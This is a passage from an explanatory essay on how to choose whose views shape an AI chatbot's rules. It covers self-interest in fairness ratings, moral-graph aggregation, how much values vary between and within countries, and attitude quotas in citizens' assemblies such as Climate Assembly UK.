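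The comparison also has no group from the general public, so it can't show that the differences come from marginalisation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) lists some of the statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked about 1,000 American adults to write rules for a chatbot. One is that the AI should "remain unbiased and state only proven facts". The wish for impartiality may therefore be common among people who don't build chatbots, whatever their background.

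Differences between the four communities are even less certain. Only four of the rules from the women's groups (19 percent) were about being considerate, and none from the Latino groups were. Focus groups of this size are better at finding rules that a developer has missed than at measuring how many people want them. More recent work combines the two kinds of knowledge. For instance, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a test for health chatbots whose categories and judgments come from both community members and medical or other specialists.

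### The affected are also interested parties

A defendant may call an algorithm unfair because they understand it better than other people do, because they want to be released, or for both reasons. That makes it hard to decide how much weight their judgment deserves.

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) measured the effect of self-interest directly. They recruited 590 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them that the site was testing an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives workers access to better-paid tasks. Each worker read how the algorithm was developed and how often it made mistakes about different groups, learned whether it had awarded them the qualification, and then rated the fairness of the process on a seven-point scale.

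In fact there was no algorithm, and the researchers had assigned passes and fails at random. Workers who failed rated the process 1.03 points less fair than workers who passed. The researchers also randomly varied what workers read about the algorithm's errors. Some read that it made mistakes about 6 percent of the time for both men and women, and others that it did so for 2.6 percent of men and 10.7 percent of women, with similar gaps by age and race. The unequal error rates lowered the fairness rating by only 0.40 points, so a worker's own result mattered more than twice as much as evidence of bias against whole groups.

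Because the outcome was random, workers who failed had no special knowledge of the algorithm that could explain their lower ratings. Even workers who had expected to fail gave lower ratings when they did. Average ratings did not clearly differ by gender, age, race or education, although failing lowered ratings more among women and less among people with postgraduate degrees.

This is good evidence that having a stake changes people's judgments of fairness, but it applies to winners as well as losers. The experiment had no group of workers who received no result, so we can't tell whether failing made people too harsh or passing made them too generous. If a company removed everyone who had lost from an algorithm's decisions, the answers of those who had gained would bias the sample in the other direction. People can also have a stake in decisions made about others, as taxpayers do in welfare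 rules and shopkeepers do in bail.

The experiment also gives organisers a reason to specify whom they mean by "affected". By its estimate, a panel made up only of people the algorithm had rejected would rate it about half a point lower than a panel with equal numbers of winners and losers. For bail, an organiser could recruit people whom judges had released, people whom they had detained, and victims of crime. Where possible, it would also help to ask people about a rule before they know how it will affect them.

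Self-interest doesn't seem to explain everything affected people say, because experience alone can apparently change a person's view of what is fair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Lea Cassar and Arnd Klein in which participants who had experienced an economic failure were more likely to favour redistribution, even when they had no money of their own at stake.

The answers about bail don't follow a simple pattern of self-interest either. A defendant with a criminal record would have good reason to object to the use of prior adult offences. Yet people who had attended a hearing rated the use of these offences only 0.32 points lower than others did, a difference that could be due to chance, and they rated the current charge about the same. They objected mainly to the use of juvenile records. White participants found the use of juvenile felonies less fair than other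 participants did, although White people are less likely to be arrested as juveniles. This is the opposite of what we would expect from self-interest.

Welfare claimants are another example. In December 2024, Dong and colleagues had 800 Americans choose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and accuracy. When people answered for themselves, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants, even though claimants were the ones waiting for the money, and gave accuracy slightly less weight. The researchers suggest that claimants may care about something else that non-claimants fail to recognise.

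None of these results rules out self-interest, since a defendant may have a juvenile record and a claimant may distrust any new system that could stop a payment. But they suggest that organisers should ask affected people for reasons as well as ratings, because others can check a reason whatever the motives of the person who gives it. For example, they can check a claim that police in one district arrest teenagers for things they ignore in another.

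### Letting everyone judge what experience teaches

Klingefjord and colleagues propose a procedure in which people with relevant experience can put forward a value, but the other participants decide whether it is better than their own. The procedure produces what they call a *moral graph* and does not require a quota for experience.

They tried it on 500 Americans matched to the population on age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should attend to when answering. If the participant began with a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked what was important behind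 it, or about a time when the participant had acted on it. It summarised the interview as a *values card*, a title with a short list of things to attend to.

GPT-4 also wrote short stories about imaginary people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and judged whether the person had become wiser, meaning that the new value either clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with something else that matters. If most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

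They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. It models a walker who follows arrows towards wiser values and occasionally jumps to a value at random. A value's score is the share of time the walker spends there. If there are three values, with arrows from B to A and from A to D, counting incoming arrows ties A and D at one each. If the walker jumps 15 percent of the time, the customary setting, and also whenever it reaches a value with no outgoing arrow, D scores 47 percent, A 34 percent and B 18 percent. D ranks above A because participants preferred it to A, which they in turn preferred to B.

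To see whether this favours experience, the researchers looked for conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. They found 60, which had produced 20 values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of these conversations (22 percent). It rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking as the researchers added more participants' judgments to the graph.

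According to the paper's abstract, the process "often" brings the values of people with experience to the top, but this result covers one value in one scenario. It does not include the positions of the other 19 values, or how many people without the experience also named "Informed Autonomy". The same value fell slightly when the researchers simply counted votes, so whether the judgments favoured experience depended on the aggregation rule.

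Aggregation also mattered when every participant came from an underserved group. In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues had people with disabilities and people from the Global South discuss how an image generator should depict people such as nurses or chief executives. Many of their values converged despite their different backgrounds, but the winning proposal depended on the voting method and on whether everyone had the same number of votes.

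The moral graph partly addresses the problem of self-interest. A defendant can propose a value that suits defendants, but it will rise only if other people consider it wiser than the alternatives. However, those people could vote down a value because they don't see its point. Non-claimants, for example, misjudged what welfare claimants wanted even when they were paid to be accurate. The stories are meant to help voters understand the values, but GPT-4 wrote them, and a persuasive story might sway the vote.

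The procedure also can't promote a value that nobody proposes. Abortion is common enough for a sample of 500 to include dozens of people who have had or considered one. But if only one person in 500 has had an experience, a random sample of 500 has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. For rare illnesses or unusual court cases, organisers would still have to find the people affected.

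## How much depends on the country, and how much on differences within it?

A company with users in many countries has to divide its sample among those countries before it can match participants on age, politics or experience. If it divides 1,000 participants evenly among 20 countries, each country gets 50. Two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education make 24 combinations, so each country would have about two people per combination. With five countries, there would be about eight, but nobody from any other country would take part.

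### Splitting the disagreement in two

Suppose the company asks people in two equally large countries whether a chatbot should encourage a young woman to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes. In one country 60 percent say yes, and in the other 40 percent do. Statisticians divide the disagreement into two parts:

total variance = variance of the country averages + average variance within countries

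Suppose 60 percent of people say yes to a question in one country and 40 percent in another of equal size. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each country's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.01, and the other 0.24 is within them. Country therefore explains only 4 percent of the variance, a share called the *intraclass correlation*, even though the majority says yes in one country and no in the other.

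How the company should handle those 4 percent depends on whether it wants one norm for the world or one for each country. The table is based on many hypothetical countries whose averages typically lie 10 points from the world average, so the country's share is again 4 percent. The company picks some of these countries at random, draws a random sample of people in each and weights the countries equally.

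| Design | Typical error in the world average | Typical error in one country's average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 countries, 200 people each | 4.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 20 countries, 50 people each | 2.7 points | 6.9 points |

If the company wants a single worldwide norm, it does better to sample more countries, even though 96 percent of the disagreement is within countries, because adding people from the same five countries can't reduce the error that comes from having picked those five. If it wants separate national norms, it does better with fewer countries and more people in each.

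### Which values vary most by country

Researchers' estimates of culture's share of the variance range from 2 to 36 percent, according to *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025). The estimates differ partly because the researchers asked about different things. The paper calculates the country's share separately for 243 questions from the World Values Survey and a related European survey, with about 147,000 participants in 88 countries. Answers about religion, sexuality, social ties and outsiders varied a lot by country, more than answers about economic values, science and technology, and the qualities people want in children. A company therefore has more reason to match its sample on country when writing an AI's rules about premarital sex than when writing its rules about explaining vaccines.

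People in different countries agree on basic values more than they disagree. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three collections of surveys, which covered students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and representative samples from 62 countries around the world. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, competence and relationships with others as highly important. Only conformity, which means restraining oneself so as not to upset others or break social expectations, looked like a value that people within a country share and people elsewhere do not. The question about the job abroad is partly about conformity, so answers to it may differ between countries more than answers to most questions would.

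People's judgments of particular cases can also vary little by country. *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* analyses 2.6 million ratings by 11,481 participants in 45 countries, who rated 120 people on 13 traits. Country and region accounted for 3.2 percent of the variance on average, while participants' personal habits of judgment accounted for about 29 percent. Davani and colleagues found similar proportions in their 21-country study of offensive comments.

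### Four Asian cultures

None of these figures measures how much a company would lose by recruiting only one kind of person in each country. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested this with Re3Culture, a dataset they built from people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They describe it as covering more than 700 participants, and they count 924 completed value questionnaires, with 342 from Singapore and between 186 and 210 from each of the other countries.

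Participants had to belong to the culture being studied, which the researchers judged from several signs together, including nationality, ethnicity, language, family background, length of residence and the culture they said they identified with. The researchers sampled across age and gender everywhere, and across whatever else seemed to matter locally: five regions in China, metropolitan and other areas in Japan and South Korea, and ethnicity in Singapore. They wanted enough people in each group to study differences, and did not try to match each country's exact proportions.

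The choice of screening criteria also affects which population dimensions the sample represents. A recent migrant to Singapore might use the same chatbot as everyone else and be affected by its rules, but would probably fail a test of cultural affiliation. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which excludes people whose views may differ because they lack that familiarity.

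Everyone answered a 21-item questionnaire that measures ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. Yao and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 5 and averaged the items for each value. They then subtracted the person's mean across all ten values, which removes a general tendency to agree with everything. Averaging these scores over a group gives a profile of ten numbers. The distance between two groups is the average gap between their profiles:

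distance = (gap on value 1 + gap on value 2 + … + gap on value 10) ÷ 10

where each gap counts as positive. The average distance was 0.354 between cultures and 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture. Profiles from a single demographic group also lay further from the full national sample than profiles from random subsets did. Yao and colleagues conclude that cultural affiliation is not enough, and that a sample also needs broad coverage within each culture.

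The comparison probably overstates the differences within cultures, because small groups differ by chance. Two groups with identical values would still get slightly different averages, and since every gap counts as positive, these chance gaps add up. The formula doesn't correct for this. Each culture had at least 186 people in the sample, but an age band or ethnic minority within one may have had a few dozen or fewer.

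To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose individual scores typically lie 0.8 points from their group's average. Chance alone would then produce a distance of about 0.06 between two whole cultures, leaving a real distance of about 0.35. The table applies the same calculation to demographic groups of different sizes. It treats real differences and chance differences as independent, so their squares add.

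| People in each demographic group | Distance from chance alone | Real distance if the measured one is 0.306 |
|---|---|---|
| 93 (half of the Japanese sample) | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

If most of the demographic groups had 30 people or more, the demographic differences are still around three quarters as large as the cultural ones. If many had about ten, most of the measured distance could be noise. The random subsets can't be used to tell which is the case, because they contained 20 to 80 percent of each national sample, or at least 37 people, regardless of the demographic group's size.

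The choice of countries probably also made demographic groups look more important relative to culture. China, Japan and South Korea share a Confucian history, and Singapore has a large Chinese population. If the study had included Sweden or Nigeria, the average distance between cultures would probably have been larger.

Even so, most of the variety that a sample should capture is inside each country, whether or not age and gender are good ways to find it. Under the same assumption about individual scores, a gap of 0.354 on one value between two equally large cultures would explain only about 5 percent of the variance among all their people.

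Re3Culture also gives a reason not to rely on questionnaires about basic values when choosing whom to recruit. Participants ranked the values that should guide the answer to specific questions, such as whether neighbours should press one another to save electricity during a heatwave. Their questionnaire scores predicted which of two values they ranked higher about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The order also changed with the topic. People gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and rights, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity on personal life choices. A sample that matches a country's average on conformity could therefore still give the wrong answer about the job abroad.

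The wording of the request also matters. When participants answered once for themselves and once for what they thought their community expected, the two sets of answers differed. A company that asks a few people in each country to describe national values, such as "Japanese values", needs fewer participants, but it measures what people believe their neighbours think. Yao and colleagues warn that such answers may favour the most visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people want.

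### Clusters of countries from a self-selected crowd

The best-known comparison of countries on the ethics of AI, the Moral Machine experiment (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), had no sampling plan. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, for example an elderly pedestrian or a child. The site collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

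"The Moral Machine experiment" compared the average preferences of the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and found three broad clusters, which it called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young over the old was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, than in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. By contrast, participants' own age, sex, education, income, politics and religiosity made little difference to their choices.

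The cluster analysis compares country averages, which leave out the variance between individuals, so it can't show whether country matters more than differences within it. With so many participants, even tiny differences between countries become visible, and the clusters would look the same whether country explained 2 percent of the variance or 30.

Self-selection may also distort comparisons between countries. Most participants were young, male and university-educated, and all had chosen to play a game about self-driving cars. Such people may resemble one another across borders more than their compatriots do, which would make countries look too similar. But they may form a narrower elite in a poor country than in a rich one, which could create differences that the two populations don't have. Awad and colleagues reweighted answers by demographic traits as a check and took the result as a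 sign that the data were reliable. But as with the American opt-in panels, such weights can't correct for differences between the young men who played and those who didn't.

A 2020 follow-up used the same website to put three versions of the trolley problem to 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, participants found it more acceptable to divert a trolley towards one person than to push someone in front of it. As with the eight facts about defendants, the ranking varied less between countries than the level of approval did, so a company that adopts only the most popular rules may have less need to match on country. However, the follow-up drew on the same kind of volunteers, so it can't show whether the wider public would agree.

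### One hundred people from each country

A company can avoid much of the self-selection by starting from an existing random survey. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed nationally representative samples in 92 countries, usually face to face and with at least 1,200 people per country. They drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, choosing most of the countries to cover different cultural regions.

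They compared combinations of dimensions by how much of the variation in people's answers about values each one explained, and chose sex, age and education. To decide how many people they needed, they simulated 10,000 samples of each size for every country. For each sample, they calculated the share of people who would have to move to a different one of the 24 groups defined by sex, age and education for the sample to match the country exactly. With 100 people, this share stayed below 5 percent in at least 99 percent of the simulations.

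The design ensures that the sample matches the country's demographic mix, but matching its values is much harder. If 55 percent of a country favours a rule, a random sample of 100 will fail to find a majority about 18 times in 100, and stratification would barely change that. Traits outside the design also vary by chance. For example, a religious minority with 14 percent of the population would usually get between 7 and 21 of the 100 places. These errors are at least random, unlike the bias of an opt-in panel.

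The PLURAL dataset contains roughly 500,000 comparisons between two chatbot replies, based on survey answers from 2,000 people, none of whom saw the replies. Language models invented the situations and wrote both replies from each person's answers. The models may fill gaps in the survey with stereotypes. When Yao and colleagues had models simulate members of the four Asian cultures, the results varied less than real people's answers and tended to be closer to the values of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. This should be less of a problem in PLURAL because its models worked from a real person's answers.

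Agarwal and colleagues also found that a simple statistical model could tell which of five countries a person came from 89 percent of the time, using only their survey answers. This is compatible with the finding that country explains little, because small differences add up over many questions. In the example of the job abroad, guessing a person's country from one answer would be right 60 percent of the time. With 41 unrelated questions that each divided the countries 60 to 40, a guess based on the majority of the answers would be right about 90 percent of the time. Countries can have recognisable profiles even when people within them disagree about nearly every question.

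### Counting countries or counting people

PLURAL samples 100 people each from India and Iceland, although India has more than 3,000 times as many inhabitants. Equal samples make sense because PLURAL is meant for studying countries separately. But if a company pooled the answers into one worldwide norm without weighting them, each Icelander would count more than 3,000 times as much as each Indian.

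Suppose a company serves two countries, a large one with 90 million adults and a small one with 10 million. In the large country, 40 percent of adults want the chatbot to encourage the young woman to go abroad, and in the small one 80 percent do. Weighting by population gives 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80, or 44 percent support, so a company that follows the majority rejects the rule. Weighting the countries equally gives 60 percent, so it adopts the rule. This 16-point difference is far larger than most of the errors from a poor demographic mix. Better sampling can't remove it, because both figures are correct, the first as the share of all adults who support the rule and the second as the average of the two countries' levels of support.

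To learn more about small countries, the company can recruit equal numbers from each country and weight the answers by population afterwards, as it can with the regions of a single country. If it divides 1,000 participants by population, the small country gets 100, and the estimate of its support has a standard error of 4 points. With 500 participants from each country, that falls to 1.8 points, while the standard error of the population-weighted figure rises only from 1.5 points to 2.0.

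It could also let the chatbot follow the majority in each country instead of setting a worldwide norm. The chatbot would then match the wishes of 62 million of the 100 million adults, compared with 56 million if it rejected the rule everywhere and 44 million if it adopted the rule everywhere. But it would still go against the wishes of 36 million adults in the large country, more than three times the adult population of the small one.

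## What have citizens' assemblies learned about matching on attitudes?

The organisers of a citizens' assembly have to get the mix of people right when they choose the members. Members vote as equals, so organisers can't correct a poor match afterwards by weighting answers, as a company surveying 1,000 people can. Organisers also have few places to fill. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports that the median process in an OECD database has 40 participants, and that three quarters have fewer than 78.

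Most organisers match members to the population on age, gender, place of residence and education, as the German assembly on democracy did. Some also match on views about the issue. *Representative*, part of the British charity Involve's standard for citizens' assemblies, treats random selection with demographic strata as essential. It lists selection by attitude as desirable "where relevant", alongside recruiting at least 100 members.

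The standard gives examples of relevant attitudes, such as concern for the environment and trust in government, but no test for relevance. It does require organisers to know already, from an election or a sound survey, how common the attitude is. In practice, the attitudes an assembly can match are mostly those that pollsters have already asked about.

### Climate concern

Six committees of the House of Commons set up Climate Assembly UK to advise on how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. In November 2019 the organisers sent letters to 30,000 households, and 1,748 people replied that they were willing and free to attend. The invitation might well have appealed most to people who already worried about the climate.

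The organisers therefore asked volunteers a question that Ipsos MORI had asked the public that July: "How concerned, if at all, are you about climate change?" A computer then selected 110 people, matching them to the population on their answers and on age, gender, ethnicity, education, region and urban or rural residence. The table compares the number of places given to people at each level of concern with a strictly proportional share.

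| Level of concern | UK public | Proportional share of 110 places | Places given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 51.8% | 57.0 | 54 |
| Fairly concerned | 33.2% | 36.5 | 36 |
| Not very concerned | 9.3% | 10.2 | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5.1% | 5.6 | 3 |
| Other | 0.6% | 0.7 | 1 |

Some of the differences between the assembly and the population were deliberate. Climate Assembly UK chose 105 members to match the population and used the other five places for groups that were very small or likely to drop out. Together, the two groups less concerned about climate change got about three more places than their share of the population.

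Within that total, people who were not concerned at all got only about half their share of places. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) reports that the pool of volunteers held too few of them to fill a proportional number. The organisers in effect used people who were "not very concerned" as substitutes. The two groups may well differ, since someone who rejects the idea of a climate problem will raise different objections from someone who thinks it less urgent than hospital waiting lists. Members also did much of their work at small tables, and with only three people who were not concerned at all, some tables had none.

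A hypothetical proposal shows roughly how much the quotas on concern could have affected a vote. Suppose it is supported by 80 percent of very concerned people, 60 percent of the fairly concerned, 30 percent of the not very concerned and 10 percent of the not at all concerned. Public support is then 65 percent. Suppose also that 7 percent of very concerned people and 4.5 percent of everyone else accepted the invitation, which fits the overall response rate of 5.8 percent. Very concerned people would then have made up 63 percent of the volunteers, and support in an assembly drawn at random from those volunteers would have averaged 68 percent. With the places as they were actually allocated, support would have been about 64 percent.

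On these assumptions, the quotas reduce the error from about 3 points to about 1 point in the opposite direction. This is modest compared with the typical chance error for a group of this size, which is 4 to 5 points. The improvement would be larger if concern affected volunteering more strongly, or if people at different levels of concern disagreed more.

### The Brexit vote

The Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, which met in Manchester in September 2017, matched its members on how they had voted in the EU referendum. Its organisers, a research team led from University College London, wanted to know what trade and migration policies the public would favour after Brexit. They thought nobody would take the results seriously if most members had voted to remain, and that demographic quotas couldn't rule this out.

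The organisers recruited from an online panel. They surveyed 5,000 people and found that 27 percent of Remain voters were interested in attending, compared with 22 percent of Leave voters and 15 percent of non-voters. A random draw from those interested would have been about 52 percent Remain voters and 41 percent Leave voters. With quotas, the 50 members comprised 25 Leave voters, 22 Remain voters and 3 non-voters, which brought the balance between the two sides close to the referendum result.

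The quotas still left non-voters underrepresented. Non-voters were 28 percent of the electorate, but the organisers set aside only 6 of 53 places for them and filled just three, even after contacting every available non-voter. A quota can't be filled if too few people volunteer, and people who stay away from elections may also stay away from assemblies.

The members also differed from the public on immigration, even though the organisers had matched them on the referendum vote. The members had rated whether immigration was good or bad for the British economy on a seven-point scale. The organisers counted the two most favourable answers as permissive and the two least favourable as restrictive.

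| Attitude to immigration | UK electorate | Assembly members |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 24% | 39% |
| Mixed | 51% | 45% |
| Restrictive | 25% | 16% |

Chance alone would produce such a large surplus of permissive members only about once or twice in 100 draws. People with permissive views seem to have been more likely to accept the invitation, even among those who had voted the same way. Because the assembly was making recommendations on migration, this attitude probably affected its conclusions more than the vote the organisers had matched. The organisers concluded that future assemblies on divisive subjects should consider matching on further attitudes.

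The two assemblies matched on attitudes for somewhat different reasons. People across Britain saw the past vote as the dividing line, so matching on it protected the assembly's credibility. Concern about climate change was closer to the question members had to answer. An organiser who can match on only one attitude may have to choose between the one outsiders will check and the one that best predicts the recommendations.

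### Who accepts an invitation?

Very few people accept an invitation to take part. Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4 percent across the 343 processes in the OECD database with a usable figure, and nine in ten had a rate below 11 percent. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because organisers count acceptance in different ways. For the Brexit assembly, the rate was 55 percent if it included everyone who liked the idea in principle, or 23 percent if it included only those who agreed to enter the pool.

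A low acceptance rate biases an assembly only if people's reasons for declining are related to their views on the topic. Spada and Peixoto cite research by Vincent Jacquet on why people decline invitations. Besides scheduling conflicts, the reasons included a focus on private life, doubts about their own political ability, dislike of public meetings, alienation from politics and the belief that the assembly would change nothing. Several of these reasons could easily be related to what a person would recommend.

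In the year before the Brexit assembly met, 76 percent of its members had taken part in politics in some way, such as by contacting a politician or joining a protest, compared with 52 percent of the electorate. An assembly on AI could also overrepresent politically active people, even if it matched the public on age, education and concern about AI.

*Are local climate assemblies politically representative of the macropublic they represent* (2024) compares the political identity of participants in Herefordshire's climate assembly with that of the county. It finds significantly fewer Conservatives in the assembly than a random draw would likely give. The data come from a follow-up survey, so some of the gap may be due to members who didn't answer or who changed their politics after taking part.

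Organisers can try to correct for self-selection by estimating how likely each kind of person is to volunteer. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* proposes doing this by comparing the pool of volunteers with a survey of the population. The lottery then gives volunteers a higher chance of selection if people like them rarely volunteer. If one type of person accepts an invitation 2 percent of the time and another 6 percent, a volunteer of the first type is three times as likely to get a seat as one of the second. When the estimates are right and the pool is large enough, everyone in the population has nearly the same chance of serving.

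Like quotas, this method can correct only for traits recorded for both the volunteers and the population, so it would probably treat a shy graduate and an outgoing one as equally likely to volunteer.

### Do assemblies claim too much?

Spada and Peixoto argue that organisers and advocates should stop justifying assemblies on the grounds that they are representative. They think early writers were suitably cautious about this claim, but that the caution disappeared as assemblies became popular.

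They first argue that a small group can be unrepresentative even when it is chosen at random, since support for a policy in a group of 40 can differ from public support by as much as 15 points. They add that refusals bias the sample, as do incomplete lists such as electoral registers, which leave out many immigrants and homeless people.

They also reject the common reply that stratification makes up for small numbers, because even five traits can combine into more than 1,000 types of person. This is a good objection to the claim that a small assembly represents every combination of traits.

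The objection is weaker against ordinary quotas, which set a total for each trait separately. Climate Assembly UK could not include every combination of traits, but it brought the proportions of young people, graduates and city dwellers close to the public's. Matching these proportions can reduce bias even when some combinations are missing.

Unlike surveys, citizens' assemblies involve deliberation, so members influence one another. Spada and Peixoto distinguish *input representativeness*, how well members' opinions match the public's before they meet, from *output representativeness*, how closely their conclusions match those the public would reach after the same process. Quotas on attitudes affect the input. A persuasive speaker or a bad-tempered discussion can then sway a whole group, so even a perfect match at the start doesn't guarantee representative conclusions.

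Members' views change after they are selected. Involve found that the share of Climate Assembly UK members who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 46 percent to 56 percent between January and May 2020. It reached 72 percent a year after the assembly ended, while concern among the public stayed about the same. The organisers had adjusted the number of very concerned members by only a few places, so deliberation and later events changed the mix far more than selection had.

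The public might have become equally concerned after six weekends of evidence, so this change does not indicate bias. But nobody can observe what an entire population would think after deliberating. The match on concern therefore shows that the assembly started with the right range of views, but not that its recommendations represent the public's.

Many guides recommend that assemblies adopt only proposals with about 80 percent support, and some advocates now cite such thresholds in reply to doubts about representativeness. If 80 percent of members support a proposal, the assembly would have to overstate public support by more than 30 points for less than half the public to support it. The threshold gives much less protection against rejecting a proposal that the public widely supports. A proposal with 82 percent public support would often fail by chance in an assembly of 40.

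Spada and Peixoto would rather justify assemblies as a remedy for particular exclusions, or as a way to stop organised minorities from dominating a decision. An organiser who adopted the first justification would look for people whom existing institutions ignore, and would have less reason to match the population's attitudes. But a developer that wants to know what the public thinks still needs a representative sample.

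### Which kind of person do people feel represented by?

Organisers who want the public to recognise itself in an assembly also need to know which similarities people care about. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) reports two *conjoint experiments* that tested this. In these experiments, people chose between imaginary candidates whose traits varied at random and independently of one another, so the researchers could estimate how much each trait affected the choice.

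Participants chose which of two candidates would better represent them "as someone who shares a similar background, experiences, and concerns". The candidates varied in gender, age group, ethnicity, level of education, disability status, region and type of area, and each trait usually had an even chance of matching the participant's.

In the first survey, 1,151 people in the UK each made five choices of candidates for an assembly on various issues and five for an assembly on climate change. The candidates' descriptions also included their political party for the general assembly and their level of concern about climate change for the climate assembly. In the second survey, 576 people each made ten choices for a climate assembly, and the descriptions included both party and concern.

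The table shows roughly how many percentage points less likely participants were to choose a candidate who differed from them on each trait. The age and gender figures average the estimates for separate groups of participants. The party and concern figures are calculated from how accurately each trait alone predicted people's choices.

| Trait on which the candidate differs | General assembly | Climate assembly, only concern shown | Climate assembly, both shown |
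|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 27 | not shown | 19 |
| Climate concern | not shown | 29 | 15 |
| Age group | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Gender | 9 | 7 | 3 |

Party and concern outweighed every demographic trait, including those not in the table. When participants could see both, party mattered somewhat more than concern, even though the assembly was about climate change. A simple model using only demographic traits correctly predicted 60 percent of the choices in the second survey, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding party raised this to 66 percent, and adding concern instead raised it to 65 percent. Adding both raised it to 69 percent, because each gave participants information that the other didn't.

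Demographic traits still mattered, more to some people than to others. In the general assembly, a candidate of a different age from their own lost about 21 points among participants under 30 but only about 10 among the oldest group. A candidate of a different gender lost 12 points among women and 5 among men. Kalayci and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they made many comparisons and did not formally test the differences between groups.

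Very concerned participants strongly preferred candidates as concerned as themselves to less concerned ones, but fairly concerned participants had no comparable objection to candidates who were more concerned than they were. Having too many very concerned members might therefore trouble fairly concerned people less than having too few would trouble very concerned people, although both would distort an average by the same amount.

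The experiment is a limited guide to quotas. It measures whom people would choose to represent them personally, and someone might want a like-minded representative but still prefer a balanced assembly. The word "concerns" in the question may also have drawn attention to climate concern. The participants came from Prolific, an opt-in website for paid research, and people who never join such sites may choose differently.

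Some participants distrusted the exercise. One wrote, "I couldn't care less about my representative's background", and wanted only someone who shared their views. Another thought gender, ethnicity and disability were irrelevant to who represented them personally, but still wanted people from those groups in the assembly. When the second survey asked what other traits would help, the most common suggestions, from 27 people, were qualities such as listening and openness, but no polling firm publishes figures on how common these qualities are.

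### Does matching on party also match concern?

An organiser who finds it awkward to ask about climate concern may hope that party quotas will balance it anyway. Kalayci and colleagues tested this by simulation, using the 1,151 people from their first survey as a pool of volunteers. They drew 250 panels of 40 people in each of four ways, first at random and then with progressively more quotas. For the panels with quotas, they used LEXIMIN, which keeps people's chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow.

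They measured the mismatch on climate concern by *total variation distance*. For each of the four levels of concern, they took the gap between its share of the panel and its share of the pool, counted every gap as positive, added them up and halved the sum:

mismatch = ½ × (gap for "very" + gap for "fairly" + gap for "not very" + gap for "not at all")

The mismatch is the share of the panel that would have to move to a different level of concern for the panel to match the pool. Suppose a panel has 18 very concerned members, 16 fairly concerned, 5 not very concerned and 1 not at all concerned. In the pool's proportions, a panel of 40 would have 15.1, 17.4, 6.0 and 1.5. The panel has 2.9 too many very concerned members and 2.9 too few across the other three levels, so the mismatch is 2.9 ÷ 40, or 0.07. No panel of 40 can reach exactly zero, because the pool's proportions don't give whole numbers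 of people.

| How the panel was chosen | Average mismatch on concern | Equivalent number of the 40 places |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.094 | 3.8 |
| Quotas for seven demographic traits | 0.095 | 3.8 |
| Quotas for demographic traits and party | 0.091 | 3.6 |
| Quotas for demographic traits, party and concern | 0.035 | 1.4 |

The first three averages are so close that the differences could be due to chance in the 250 draws. Only quotas for concern clearly reduced the mismatch. Kalayci and colleagues repeated the test with panels of 20 to 80 people and with stricter and looser quotas. Demographic and party quotas sometimes reduced the average mismatch and sometimes increased it, while quotas for concern reduced it every time.

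Party made so little difference even though it was clearly related to concern. In the pool, 69 percent of Green supporters were very concerned, compared with 15 percent of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party. But most people supported parties whose supporters were divided, such as Labour, the largest group, where 45 percent were very concerned. Party explained about 11 percent of the variance in whether a person was very concerned. By the rule for proportional stratification, exact party quotas would reduce the standard error of the estimated share who were very concerned by only about 6 percent.

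The simulated panels were compared with the same pool they were drawn from, so a random draw was already right on average. The simulation therefore shows how well quotas reduce chance error, but not how well they correct self-selection, which is the main reason for using them.

The pool didn't match the country well. In the pool, 38 percent were very concerned, compared with 52 percent of the public in the 2019 poll that Climate Assembly UK used. A panel that matched the pool perfectly would have a mismatch of 0.16 with that poll, which is larger than the average for random draws in the simulation. The two surveys were taken years apart, which may explain part of the difference.

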